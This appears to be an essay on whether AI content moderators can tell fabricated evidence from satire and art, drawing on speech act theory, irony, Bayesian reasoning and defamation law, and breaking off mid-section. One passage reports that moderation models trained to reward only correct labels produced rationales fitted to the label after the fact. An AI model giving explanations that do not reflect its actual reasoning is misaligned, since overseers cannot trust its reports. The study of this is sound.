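# Can AI moderators tell what a message is meant to do? Evidence, art and satire

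## What does an AI moderator have to judge?

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, labels, restricts or removes. According to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), platforms have used machine learning for this since around 2016, and some are now replacing human reviewers with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. TikTok (2025) reported that automation identifies and takes down over 85% of the content the platform removes for breaking its rules. An AI moderator is any model that makes moderation decisions or advises the people who make them.

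Some rules depend on what a post contains, such as nudity, and others depend on what the post is meant to do. A platform that forbids fabricated evidence but welcomes satire and art has to tell them apart, even though they can look exactly alike.

In an invented example, someone uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a town's mayor taking an envelope of cash across a restaurant table. The meeting never happened. An account styled as a local news outlet posts the picture with the caption "Caught on camera". A satire site runs it under the headline "Mayor insists envelope was for recycling". An artist adds it to a page of generated pictures and calls it "Civic Portrait No. 4". The image is identical in all three places. Under a rule against fabricated evidence, the news-style post should come down or carry a prominent label, and the other two should stay up.

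Williams (2026), in *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say*, reported on an apparent deepfake of the mayor of College Park, Georgia, at a bar, kissing a man who is not her husband. She says AI was used to doctor the image and is exploring legal options.

### Four questions about one picture

People who argue about such a picture tend to call it "fake" and leave it there. The word covers at least four separate questions.

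| Who posts the mayor picture | Is it synthetic? | Is its content false? | Is it presented as fact? | Did the author mean to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-style account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Satire site | Yes | Yes, read literally | No | No |
| Artist's page | Yes | Yes, read literally | No | No |

An item is presented as fact when its author invites the audience to believe that it shows or reports something real. Of the three posts in the table, only the news-style post is presented this way. A moderator that checks just whether the picture is synthetic and whether the scene took place has no grounds for treating the three posts differently.

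An AI-generated picture can also accompany a claim that nobody has confirmed or disproved. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a picture of an elderly French couple supposedly robbed of their clothes by rioters. It found that AI had made the image but described the incident as unconfirmed. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images could not have determined whether the robbery happened. Such a detector also would not flag a genuine photograph of the mayor collecting money from a charity raffle, even if the caption called the money a bribe.

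A person can also present a falsehood as fact without lying, as when a resident believes the news-style post and shares it with the words "I knew it". The way a picture is presented can change as people share it. In August 2026 a viral image appeared to show a father in his wife's clothes collecting his son from school after the boy was suspended for bullying. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the image to an account that describes itself as satire, although a post on X had presented it as a real event. Someone who wants to deceive can also do so without a false word, by posting the raffle photograph with the caption "Mayor accepts envelope of cash".

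Some moderation schemes separate these questions on paper, but applying the distinctions is harder. X's Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts, has a form with separate fields for manipulated media, factual errors, unverified claims stated as fact, and satire (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*). In *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025) read the public notes on posts that volunteers had classed as satirical and found that they still relied on the categories of true or false and real or fake. One post used an edited screenshot to repeat an old internet joke that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the like button. Volunteers wrote four notes on it, one of which became public.

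The Community Notes form has no field for the author's intent. Platforms have reasons to leave that out, since intent is hard to prove and a false report can do damage even when its author didn't mean to deceive. TikTok's 2025 rules, as quoted in MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*, barred AI-generated content that is "misleading about matters of public importance", even if it is labeled. Because that wording concerns the effect on viewers, a strict reading could bar satire that too many people believed.

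### How the systems work

A trained classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have already sorted into allowed and forbidden. It gives each new post a score, usually read as the probability that the post breaks a rule, and the platform acts on scores above a chosen threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier never receives the written policy. It has to infer the rule from the differences between the allowed and forbidden examples. If many of the forbidden examples have captions with the words "caught on camera", those words alone may raise a post's score.

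A language model can instead be given a written policy, which it reads along with each post before returning a verdict, often with its reasoning. The platform can change a rule by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. These policies are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words of policy for the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

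OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a reasoning model then reviews. If a classifier overlooks a post, that post never reaches the reasoning model, which is better equipped to weigh its purpose. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that a language model judges present usage through a distorted record of past language.

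To moderate posts that rely on pictures, a platform needs a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Such a model can interpret the mayor's envelope together with the caption beneath it. Skoularikis and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture of a carved stone in Antarctica, posted with the remark that nobody is talking about it. Judging this post requires both parts, because the picture alone could be fantasy art, while the remark presents it as evidence for a conspiracy.

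Matching compares images without interpreting them. When reviewers judge that an image breaks a rule, Meta converts it into a string of data called a hash and stores the hash in a bank. When a copy appears, the system takes whatever action Meta has set for that bank, which may be deletion. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case in which a reviewer had mistakenly banked a political cartoon and the system removed identical copies. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210. Matching could also cause problems when the reviewer is right. If a reviewer rightly banked the news-style account's copy of the mayor picture for deletion, the system would delete the satirist's and the artist's copies too, because they match it.

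These systems usually see the item, and most see the caption, but they often lack the account's history, the conversation around the post and the venue where it first appeared. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on single posts, without the thread or the linked pages, and they name this as a limitation. Whether a system gets this context is partly a design choice. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, includes a prompt template with slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. These details would help a lot in distinguishing a satire site from a fake news outlet, as long as the biography is honest.

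Human reviewers can have just as little context. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* decision concerns a poem spread over eight Instagram images. An automated system picked out one image because it contained two slurs, and the reviewer who removed it could not see the other seven. Meta told the Board that it does not ask reviewers to infer a speaker's intent, but lets them consider it when it is "clear on the face of the content". The intent of a deadpan satirical headline often isn't clear in this way, because the name of the site may be the only sign that it is a joke.

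### Why a correct verdict proves little

A surface feature is a property of an item that a system can detect without working out what the item is for, such as its words, tone or logos, or the mangled hand that an image generator sometimes leaves. Communicative intent is what the author wants the audience to recognise the message as doing, such as reporting, joking or telling a story. (Philosophers disagree about what makes a message one of these.) It differs from an intent to deceive. Whoever runs the news-style account openly wants readers to recognise the mayor post as a report, but hides the wish to mislead them.

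A message's surface features usually correlate with its intent, so it is hard to tell which of them a model is using. Suppose a moderator follows two crude rules: flag any picture of a politician captioned "caught on camera", and pass everything from a list of known satire sites and art pages. It gets all three mayor posts right, but neither rule depends on whether a post is meant as a joke. The moderator will fail if a hoaxer uses a different caption or a comedian who isn't on the list uses the old one.

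These errors occur in practice. Bernard describes work by Kristina Gligoric and collaborators on the difference between using words and mentioning them. People who argue against hateful speech often quote it, and language models, including the latest commercial ones at the time, failed to distinguish the reply from the original in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step substantially reduced the error rate. Bernard also reports that classifiers trained on Sony PlayStation's past moderation decisions rated messages celebrating a minority group as likely discrimination, because the group's name had appeared mostly in abusive messages in the training data.

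A model's explanation may not show how it reached its label. Liu and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and at first rewarded only the correct final label. The explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced rationales fitted to the label after the fact. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, scored against a rubric, improved the explanations considerably. But a correct label with a plausible explanation is still weak evidence that the model worked out what the author was doing. Changing one thing at a time gives stronger evidence, for instance moving the same picture of the mayor from one page to another.

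### How to read the scores

Researchers summarise a moderator's performance with a few standard measures, all calculated from the same four counts. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 posts break a rule and the moderator flags 40.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator flags it | 20 | 20 |
| Moderator leaves it | 10 | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (20 + 950) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 20 out of 40, or 0.50. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator catches, 20 out of 30, or 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

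F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

A moderator that flagged nothing would also be 97% accurate, because it would get the 970 harmless posts right. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless when violations are rare. There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more posts that fabricate a bribe, but it also takes down more satire.

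Real data has the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, so flagging nothing would have been about 97% accurate. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged only posts the researchers considered unsafe (precision 1.00) but missed most of the unsafe posts (recall 0.12), giving it an F1 of 0.22. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, had an F1 of 0.60, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The recall figures are based on only about 27 unsafe posts, so a few different decisions would change them noticeably.

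Many such experiments are zero-shot, meaning the model gets instructions and the item to judge but no solved examples. In an early one, *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, the rules of 95 Reddit communities. For each community, it judged 500 comments that human moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. Its median scores were 64% for accuracy, 83% for precision and 40% for recall.

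That precision depends on half the comments being violations. A moderator with exactly those scores wrongly flags about 8% of harmless comments. On a feed where 27 posts in 1,000 break the rules, as on Bluesky, it would catch about 11 of them and flag about 80 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to roughly 12%. Tests of satire and misinformation detectors often use balanced sets too, so their precision figures also need to be lowered before anyone applies them to a live platform.

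A score also applies only to the task that was tested. The nine labels that Bluesky's system mainly applies cover sexual material, graphic media, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. None of them concerns whether a picture is presented as fact, so a model could apply all nine perfectly and still be unable to tell the news-style account's picture of the mayor from the satirist's.

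## What makes a message an assertion, a fiction or a joke?

To tell the news-style post from the satirical one, an AI moderator has to work out what each account is doing with the same picture. Philosophers of language have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s through speech act theory, which treats saying something as a way of doing something. Most of the theory's founding examples are single spoken sentences, which apply more easily to captions than to pictures.

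### Words, acts and effects

Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) separates three acts that a speaker usually performs together. The locutionary act is uttering words with a particular sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, ordering or reporting. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by doing so, such as persuading, alarming or misleading. When a man says "Shoot her!", his locutionary act includes meaning shoot by "shoot" and referring to a certain woman by "her". His illocutionary act is urging or ordering someone to shoot her. If the listener is persuaded, then persuading them is his perlocutionary act.

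Knowing what the words mean isn't enough to know what the speaker is doing. A listener may understand every word of "It is going to charge", and know which animal the speaker means, but not know whether this is a warning or a plain statement. The caption "Caught on camera" is ambiguous in the same way, since a comedian could write it too. When the person running the news-style account uses it to report a bribe, the reporting is an illocutionary act. Convincing the town that its mayor is corrupt is a perlocutionary act. That may fail, but even if every reader spots the fake, the account has still presented the picture as fact.

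Austin thought that a judge who heard what was said could decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts the speaker had performed, but not which perlocutionary ones. This division would suit a moderator, who rarely knows who believed a post. But Austin also held that a speaker hasn't warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. He called this securing uptake, which means getting the audience to recognize which speech act the speaker is performing. He set aside jokes, acting and poetry as "parasitic" uses of language that have nothing to do with the illocutionary act. His scheme therefore describes the news-style post well but doesn't cover the satirist's or the artist's.

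### Intentions that the audience is meant to see

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. The spots can't mean measles unless the patient has it, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice wanted to explain what it is for a person to mean something by a signal, as the conductor does with the bell.

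According to Grice, a speaker who wants to produce a belief means something only if the audience's recognition of that intention is supposed to help produce the belief. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but he tells the detective nothing, because he keeps his intention hidden. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he doesn't tell her so, because the head would convince her whatever he intended.

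Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, found a gap in this. Suppose that S arranges fake evidence where A will find it. A is secretly watching, and S knows this, but A doesn't know that S knows. S expects A to reason that S wouldn't go to such trouble to make A believe something unless it were true. A does recognise what S wants A to believe, and believes it for that reason, just as S intended. Yet S hasn't told A anything, because S hides part of the plan. Strawson concluded that to communicate that *p*, S must have at least four intentions:

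1. that A believe that *p*;
2. that A recognise intention 1;
3. that this recognition be part of A's reason for believing that *p*;
4. that A recognise intention 2.

He suspected that clever counterexamples might force still more conditions. He took the case to show that communication depends on intentions the speaker could openly admit to. Insinuation fails this test because the speaker wants the audience only to suspect the intention. The caption "Mayor accepts envelope of cash", under the genuine raffle photograph, openly reports a handover of money but only insinuates a bribe.

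In the paper, Strawson mainly disputed Austin's claim that illocutionary acts follow conventions. He accepted that some do. For example, only an umpire can put a batsman out by calling him out. But someone who says "The ice over there is very thin" to a skater gives a warning, and Strawson saw no need for any convention beyond those that fix what the words mean. If he is right, moderators can't have a complete list of satire markers to check. Satirists may use a recognised format, but they can also make a new kind of joke and rely on readers to see the point.

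Strawson added that speakers normally have a motive to make their intentions clear, and can do so with a comment such as "That was a warning". Deadpan satirists have this motive too, because they want readers to get the joke, but a label at the top would spoil it.

A moderator does not need to know a speaker's private thoughts to make these distinctions. Grice argued that people judge linguistic intentions much as they judge other intentions, from what is normal and what fits the situation. For example, people understand that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Grice also counted only the speaker's primary intention. If someone gives a man information to make him act, the action they hope for is not part of what they meant. By the same reasoning, a moderator could establish that the news-style account is reporting a bribe without knowing whether its owner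 wants to swing an election or sell advertising.

The analysis fits assertion imperfectly, because people sometimes inform others without caring whether they are believed. Strawson mentions speakers whose job is to offer information in a "take it or leave it" spirit. An assertion is easier to define as a speaker's commitment to the truth of what they say, whether or not anyone believes it.

### Fiction as pretended assertion

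Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, used that definition to explain how novelists can write false sentences without lying. He compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a second lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words literally, and both write ordinary declarative sentences. Shanahan is making assertions, so four rules apply to her:

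- She commits herself to the truth of what she says.
- She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not be obviously true to both her and her readers already.
- She commits herself to believing it.

Critics can fault her for breaking any of these rules. None of them applies to Murdoch, who needs no evidence that the lieutenant existed and isn't insincere if she believes he didn't.

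Searle rejected the view that Murdoch is performing a different illocutionary act, that of telling a story. He held that the meaning of a sentence generally determines which illocutionary act a speaker performs with it. If novelists performed different acts with their sentences, those sentences would need different meanings, and readers would have to relearn the language to read fiction.

John Searle argued that the novelist Iris Murdoch pretends to make assertions when she writes fiction. Pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deception, but doing so in a game of charades is not, and fiction is pretence of the second sort. A child who pretends to drive a parked car really does turn the steering wheel, and Murdoch likewise really does write sentences but only pretends to assert them. She can do this because conventions shared with readers suspend the rules that would normally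 commit her to the truth of what she writes. A liar needs no such conventions, because lying breaks the rules of assertion.

Nobody can pretend without intending to, so whether a text is fiction depends on its author's intentions. Searle held that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" identifies a text as fiction, because a novelist writes the same kinds of sentence as a reporter.

Searle's second conclusion holds for what *makes* a text fiction, but it leaves open how strongly a textual property may *indicate* fiction. "Once upon a time" is one such property. Another is Murdoch's report of what the lieutenant was thinking, which a journalist would have had no way of knowing. The literary scholar Dorrit Cohn, in *Signposts of Fictionality* (1990), treated this kind of access to a character's mind as a mark of fiction. But a hoaxer can write "he thought", and so can a journalist who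 has interviewed the man. Moderators have only indications to work with, so they need to know how reliable each one is.

Fiction can also commit its author to claims about the real world. Searle identifies these commitments by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake by inventing a detective, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route. On Searle's view, Tolstoy's opening remark in *Anna Karenina* about happy and unhappy families is a genuine assertion. A post labelled "fiction" or "satire" can therefore still make real claims.

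### Make-believe, with and without an author

Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), defended the view, rejected by Searle, that storytelling is a distinct speech act. On his account, a fiction writer intends readers to make believe the story by recognising that intention. This follows Grice's account of meaning, with make-believe in place of belief. Currie added that a fiction can be at most accidentally true, which rules out a faithful memoir published as a novel.

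Currie's reply to the argument about meaning is persuasive. People can use a sentence for different acts without changing its meaning, as when "It is going to charge" is used as a warning or a statement. Storytelling would be one more such act and would need no new vocabulary. Philosophers still argue about this, and *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends a dedicated act of fiction-making against more recent arguments that draw on Searle. Pretence also seems too broad a definition of fiction, since someone mimicking a pompous colleague pretends to assert things but may not be telling a story.

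The dispute matters little to a moderator, because Currie agrees that the author's intention decides whether a text is fiction and that two texts could match word for word while only one is fiction. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) departs further. It defines a work of fiction as something whose function is to serve as a prop in games of make-believe, as a tree stump serves as a bear when children agree to treat stumps as bears. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story, which people can read and enjoy as a story even though nobody wrote it. Function also depends on the community, so the Greek myths could be nonfiction for the ancient Greeks and fiction for modern readers.

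A moderator judging the artist's copy of the mayor picture would look for different evidence depending on the theory. Searle and Currie would look for signs of what the artist intended, while Walton would look at how people use the page. Walton's approach has an advantage when nobody clearly intended anything, as when an account posts generated pictures automatically. It also explains how a picture's role can change as it spreads. But his category of fiction is too wide to settle a moderation case by itself. He counts pictures in general as fiction because viewers imagine seeing what a picture depicts, and someone can use a picture that is fiction in this sense to inform or deceive people.

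According to all three, whether a message is an assertion, a fiction or a joke depends on a fact outside the message, so a model that sees only the image and caption can at best make a good guess.

### Irony

An ironist doesn't mean their words literally, so a moderator that takes them literally will misjudge the post. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice gave the example of a man who says "X is a fine friend" after X has betrayed his secrets to a business rival. The audience can see that the man doesn't believe this, but they assume he still has a point to make. They therefore look for a related claim he could be making, and the obvious candidate is the opposite.

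Grice later saw that this account is incomplete. If someone points at a car with a smashed window and says "Look, that car has all its windows intact", the remark is obviously false, but it is baffling rather than ironic. Irony also seems to require the speaker to express an attitude, which Grice suggested is hostile or disparaging.

In *Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction* (1981), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explained the attitude by saying that ironists echo a thought they attribute to someone else, or to people in general, and show what they think of it. A walker who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour may be echoing a friend who promised sunshine. The remark works as irony even if nobody forecast sunshine, because people generally hope for good weather. Saying "Awful weather" on a sunny day usually works only if somebody predicted rain. On this account, irony is close to quotation,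 which language models have also misjudged, as in the work by Gligoric and her collaborators on counter-speech.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, in *On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (1984), argued that an ironist pretends to be a foolish person addressing someone who will take the words seriously, and expects the real audience to recognize the pretense. One of their examples was *A Modest Proposal*, in which Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Swift was playing a man capable of making such a proposal, not repeating one that somebody had made. Sperber and Wilson can answer that the repeated thought may belong to a type of person rather than to an individual, which brings the two accounts close together.

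The satirical headline "Mayor insists envelope was for recycling" shows why the differences between these theories matter. Grice's simplest formula, which reverses the literal meaning, yields only that the mayor did not insist this, which isn't the joke. On the echo account, the headline echoes the feeble excuses that officials give when caught. On the pretence account, the site pretends to be a credulous newspaper that prints such an excuse without comment. A moderator that only checks whether the statement is false will miss both readings, because they depend on knowing what politicians in trouble tend to say and how newspapers report it.

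### Can a picture assert something?

The assertions so far have been in words, but in the mayor case people are persuaded mainly by the picture. Grice contrasted photographs with drawings. He imagined showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y "displaying undue familiarity" to Mrs X. He denied that the photograph, or the act of showing it, meant anything in his sense, because Mr X would have grown suspicious even if he had found it by accident. The effect of a drawing of the same scene depends on whether Mr X thinks its maker is trying to inform him or is doodling or making art. Abell similarly writes in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that a photograph of a politician lunching with a known criminal may convince people that she is corrupt when a drawing would not.

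Somebody chooses what an AI-generated photorealistic picture will show, as with a drawing, but viewers who don't know this treat it like a photograph, as a trace of a real event. If a person uploads the mayor picture anonymously and without a caption, hoping that others will find it and draw their own conclusions, this is more like planting the handkerchief than making a false report. A rule that covers only false assertions might miss it. A rule against fabricated evidence should cover planted pictures as well as false reports, although a planted picture gives a moderator fewer signs of the uploader's intent.

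Some theorists deny that a picture can assert anything. *Image Evidence Argument* (2010) describes Fleming's view that an unadorned image can be evidence for an argument but not part of it, because the image makes no claim. Emanuel Viebahn argued for the opposite view in *Lying with Pictures* (2019). The issue affects whether someone can lie with a picture, since philosophers widely accept that a liar must assert something they disbelieve, as Viebahn notes in *What does it take to tell a lie*.

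*How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) discusses an edited photograph that *The Mirror* printed on its front page on 9 August 1997. Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed appeared to be about to kiss, but in the original Fayed was facing another way. The paper's first argument for calling this a lie is that *The Mirror* could not plausibly deny having claimed that the two were facing each other. By contrast, suppose Bert plans to go to a party after work but wants Anne to think that he won't. If he tells her "I have to work late", he misleads her, yet he can later insist, truthfully if pedantically, that he never said he wasn't going.

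The second argument is that pictures allow the same contrast between lying and misleading as words do. Showing an unedited photograph of two people facing each other might give the false impression that they were talking, which would be misleading but arguably not a lie. Both arguments rest on the idea that liars commit themselves to something they believe to be false, which they can do with a picture as well as with a sentence.

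Ordinary speakers appear to agree that people can lie with pictures. Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023), in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, asked 623 participants to judge cases of insincere communication in words and in pictures, and found that everyday use of "lie" extends to pictures. This finding concerns how people use the word and does not settle what the commitment in lying consists in. Viebahn argues that people who commit themselves to a claim take on a responsibility to justify that they know it, and cannot consistently dismiss a challenge to do so. Pepp (2022), in *What Is the Commitment in Lying*, finds the general approach well motivated but argues that his account does not adequately explain the commitment. The weakness would show in cases like the uncaptioned upload, where the uploader can say "I only posted a picture" and it is hard to tell whether that consistently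 dismisses the challenge.

People can make a false assertion with an unedited picture. In *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue that people can use a picture indirectly with respect to either its content or its target, roughly the scene they use it to make a claim about. Someone who posts the genuine raffle photograph with the caption "At the restaurant last night" uses an accurate picture of the raffle to make a false claim about a different evening. Lewerentz and Viebahn also think something is fishy about using an outdated picture even when the resulting claim is true.

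Moderators can reasonably conclude that people use pictures to assert things, and that the surrounding words and setting usually determine what they assert. The artist who titled the image "Civic Portrait No. 4" wasn't claiming that a meeting took place in a restaurant, but the account that gave it a news-style caption was.

### How satire makes a serious point

Satire complicates the distinction between assertion and pretence because it usually involves both. When the satire site pretends to report that the mayor gave an excuse about recycling, it may be seriously asserting that the mayor is corrupt, or that the town's politicians insult the public with bad excuses. Searle observed that almost any important work of fiction conveys a message that is nowhere in its text, but admitted that there was no general theory of how pretended speech acts convey serious ones.

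His test of what counts as a mistake helps separate the layers. If no envelope ever changed hands, the satirist has made no mistake, because the envelope is part of the pretended report. If the mayor has a spotless record and nobody has ever suspected otherwise, the criticism itself may be mistaken, and people can fairly complain about it. Defamation courts face a similar problem when they ask which facts a joke implies.

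A hoaxer and a satirist may both imitate a newspaper closely. The hoaxer wants readers to think the newspaper is real and asserts what the article says. The satirist only pretends to assert it, without trying to deceive anyone. A reader who shares the satirical article as news asserts what its author only pretended to assert. A moderator should therefore judge each post separately, even if the posts share the same article.

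Calling a post satire doesn't make it satire. On Searle's view, the author's intention determines whether a text is fiction, and a hoaxer who adds "satire" to an account's biography may not have that intention. Moderators have to weigh the label with the other evidence.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how to do that weighing. It combines how common satire is to begin with (the prior) with how often a given cue appears in satire and in other posts (the likelihoods). The result is the posterior, the probability that a post with the cue is satire:

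P(satire | cue) = P(cue | satire) × P(satire) / [P(cue | satire) × P(satire) + P(cue | other) × P(other)]

In an invented example, 30% of the posts that a moderator sees are satire and the rest are sincere. An absurd detail, such as the recycling excuse, appears in 60% of the satire and 2% of the sincere posts. Then:

P(satire | absurd detail) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.194 ≈ 0.93

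Of 1,000 posts, 180 satirical ones and 14 sincere ones contain an absurd detail. A moderator that sees such a detail can be fairly confident that the post is a joke.

The rule takes the figures of 60% and 2% as given. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), derives such likelihoods from assumptions about how speakers choose their words. It begins with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who considers only what an utterance *u* literally means. A speaker, S₁, who wants to convey a state of the world *w*, prefers utterances that would lead L₀ to *w* at little cost. The pragmatic listener, L₁, then reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

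L₀(w | u) ∝ [u is true of w] × P(w)

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

∝ means "is proportional to". The bracket in the first line equals 1 if the utterance is true and 0 if it is false, and α controls how strongly the speaker favours the most informative choice.

Suppose one person wears glasses, another wears glasses and a hat, and the speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat". The speaker is equally likely to mean either person, the two words take equal effort to say, and α is 1. "Glasses" gives the literal listener a 50% chance of picking either person, while "hat" identifies the second for certain. A speaker who meant the person with the hat would therefore say "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third of the time. A speaker who meant the other person could only say "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives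 the person without a hat a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75, although the word is true of both.

In a probabilistic account of satire, the listener has to infer what the speaker is doing as well as what they are describing. Justine Kao and Goodman's *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather* (2015) models part of this inference, with a listener who jointly infers the weather, the speaker's feelings about it and which of these the speaker wants to convey. A literally false remark can then be informative because it can reveal the speaker's feelings. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) argues that this probabilistic approach suits language models better than theories in Grice's tradition, which rely on assumptions specific to humans. The approach is an attractive fit because language models are themselves predictive systems, but that does not show that they carry out this inference.

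The basic model also assumes a speaker who is trying to be understood. Deceivers choose their words for a different purpose, and one way to keep a false story online is to make it look like satire to the moderator while enough readers still believe it. Suppose that deceivers write all of the non-satirical posts in the example and copy the absurd detail into half of them. The calculation becomes:

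(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34

The cue now barely raises the probability above the moderator's initial 30%, but a feed with no sincere posts is an extreme case. If deceivers write 10% of all posts and sincere authors write 60%, and sincere authors still use an absurd detail in 2% of their posts, the cue raises the probability from 30% to about 74%.

Sincere people can also weaken the cue when they hold views as absurd as any parody, a problem known as Poe's law. The table shows how the result changes with the likelihoods and with the prior, which a moderator might base on the account or page where a post appears.

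| Prior for satire | Detail appears in satire | Detail appears in other posts | Posterior for satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 2% | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 50% | 0.96 |

The last two rows suggest that a reliable venue can outweigh a strong cue in the text. If an account almost never jokes, a post with an absurd detail is still probably not satire, even though the detail is 30 times as common in satire. A post on an established satire site is almost certainly a joke, even if deceivers elsewhere have made the detail nearly useless as evidence of satire.

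Moderators usually have several cues, but multiplying their likelihoods together is valid only if the cues are independent within each kind of post. A hoaxer who copies a satire site's template copies the absurd detail, the mock-serious tone and the fake byline together. Counting these as three independent pieces of evidence would make the moderator greatly overestimate the probability that the hoax is a joke.

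## How do defamation courts decide whether words state a fact?

American judges often have to decide whether a damaging text was a factual claim, an opinion or a joke, and they publish their reasons. Most of these disputes are defamation cases, in which someone sues over a false statement that harmed their reputation. Defamation in writing or print is called libel. Satirists often write false and unflattering things about real people, so a court that checked only for falsehood and harm would hold them liable for ordinary satire.

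Courts use a reasonable-reader test. A publisher is liable only if an ordinary reader could reasonably take the words, in context, as stating actual facts about the person suing. The author's private intent doesn't matter at this stage. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the rule to earlier disputes over strong language. In one, from 1970, a newspaper had reported that people were calling a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The developer lost because even a careless reader would have seen that nobody was accusing him of the crime.

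### Opinions that imply facts

In 1974 the Supreme Court remarked in passing that "there is no such thing as a false idea". Many lower courts concluded from this that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech fully protected anything they could classify as opinion.

*Milkovich* ended that. Michael Milkovich coached wrestling at an Ohio high school whose team got into a brawl at a match. He testified about it to the state's athletics association and later in court. A newspaper columnist, Theodore Diadiun, then wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and the school superintendent had lied under oath. When the superintendent sued separately, Ohio's highest court ruled that the column was opinion, partly because it was captioned "TD Says" and ran on the sports page.

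The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and refused to create a separate privilege for opinion. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts that support this, and adding "In my opinion" doesn't remove that implication. By contrast, nobody could prove that the statement "Mayor Jones shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin" is false. Speakers keep two protections. For a speaker to be liable for a statement on a matter of public concern, it must be possible to prove the statement false, at least when a media organisation made it. People must also be able to reasonably interpret the statement as stating actual facts. Neither protection covered Diadiun's column, since a court could compare Milkovich's testimony on the two occasions.

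Satire can imply facts in the same way. If the mayor is already under investigation for bribery, readers will take the headline about recycling as a comment on a story they know. If there is no known investigation, some may reasonably wonder whether the satirist has found evidence of bribery.

Justice Brennan dissented, although he accepted almost all of the majority's legal rule. He pointed out that Diadiun had attended the match and the first hearing but claimed no first-hand knowledge of the court hearing, which he described using words like "apparently". Brennan thought readers would recognise this as guesswork. The justices split seven to two on whether the column made a factual accusation, even though they applied essentially the same test.

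### Four factors, applied to the mayor

Before *Milkovich*, the best-known method for separating fact from opinion came from a dispute about a Marxist professor, Bertell Ollman. The University of Maryland was considering him as head of a department when the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak quoted an unnamed political scientist as saying that he had "no status within the profession". Judge Starr (1984), in *Ollman v. Evans*, ruled for the columnists after considering four factors:

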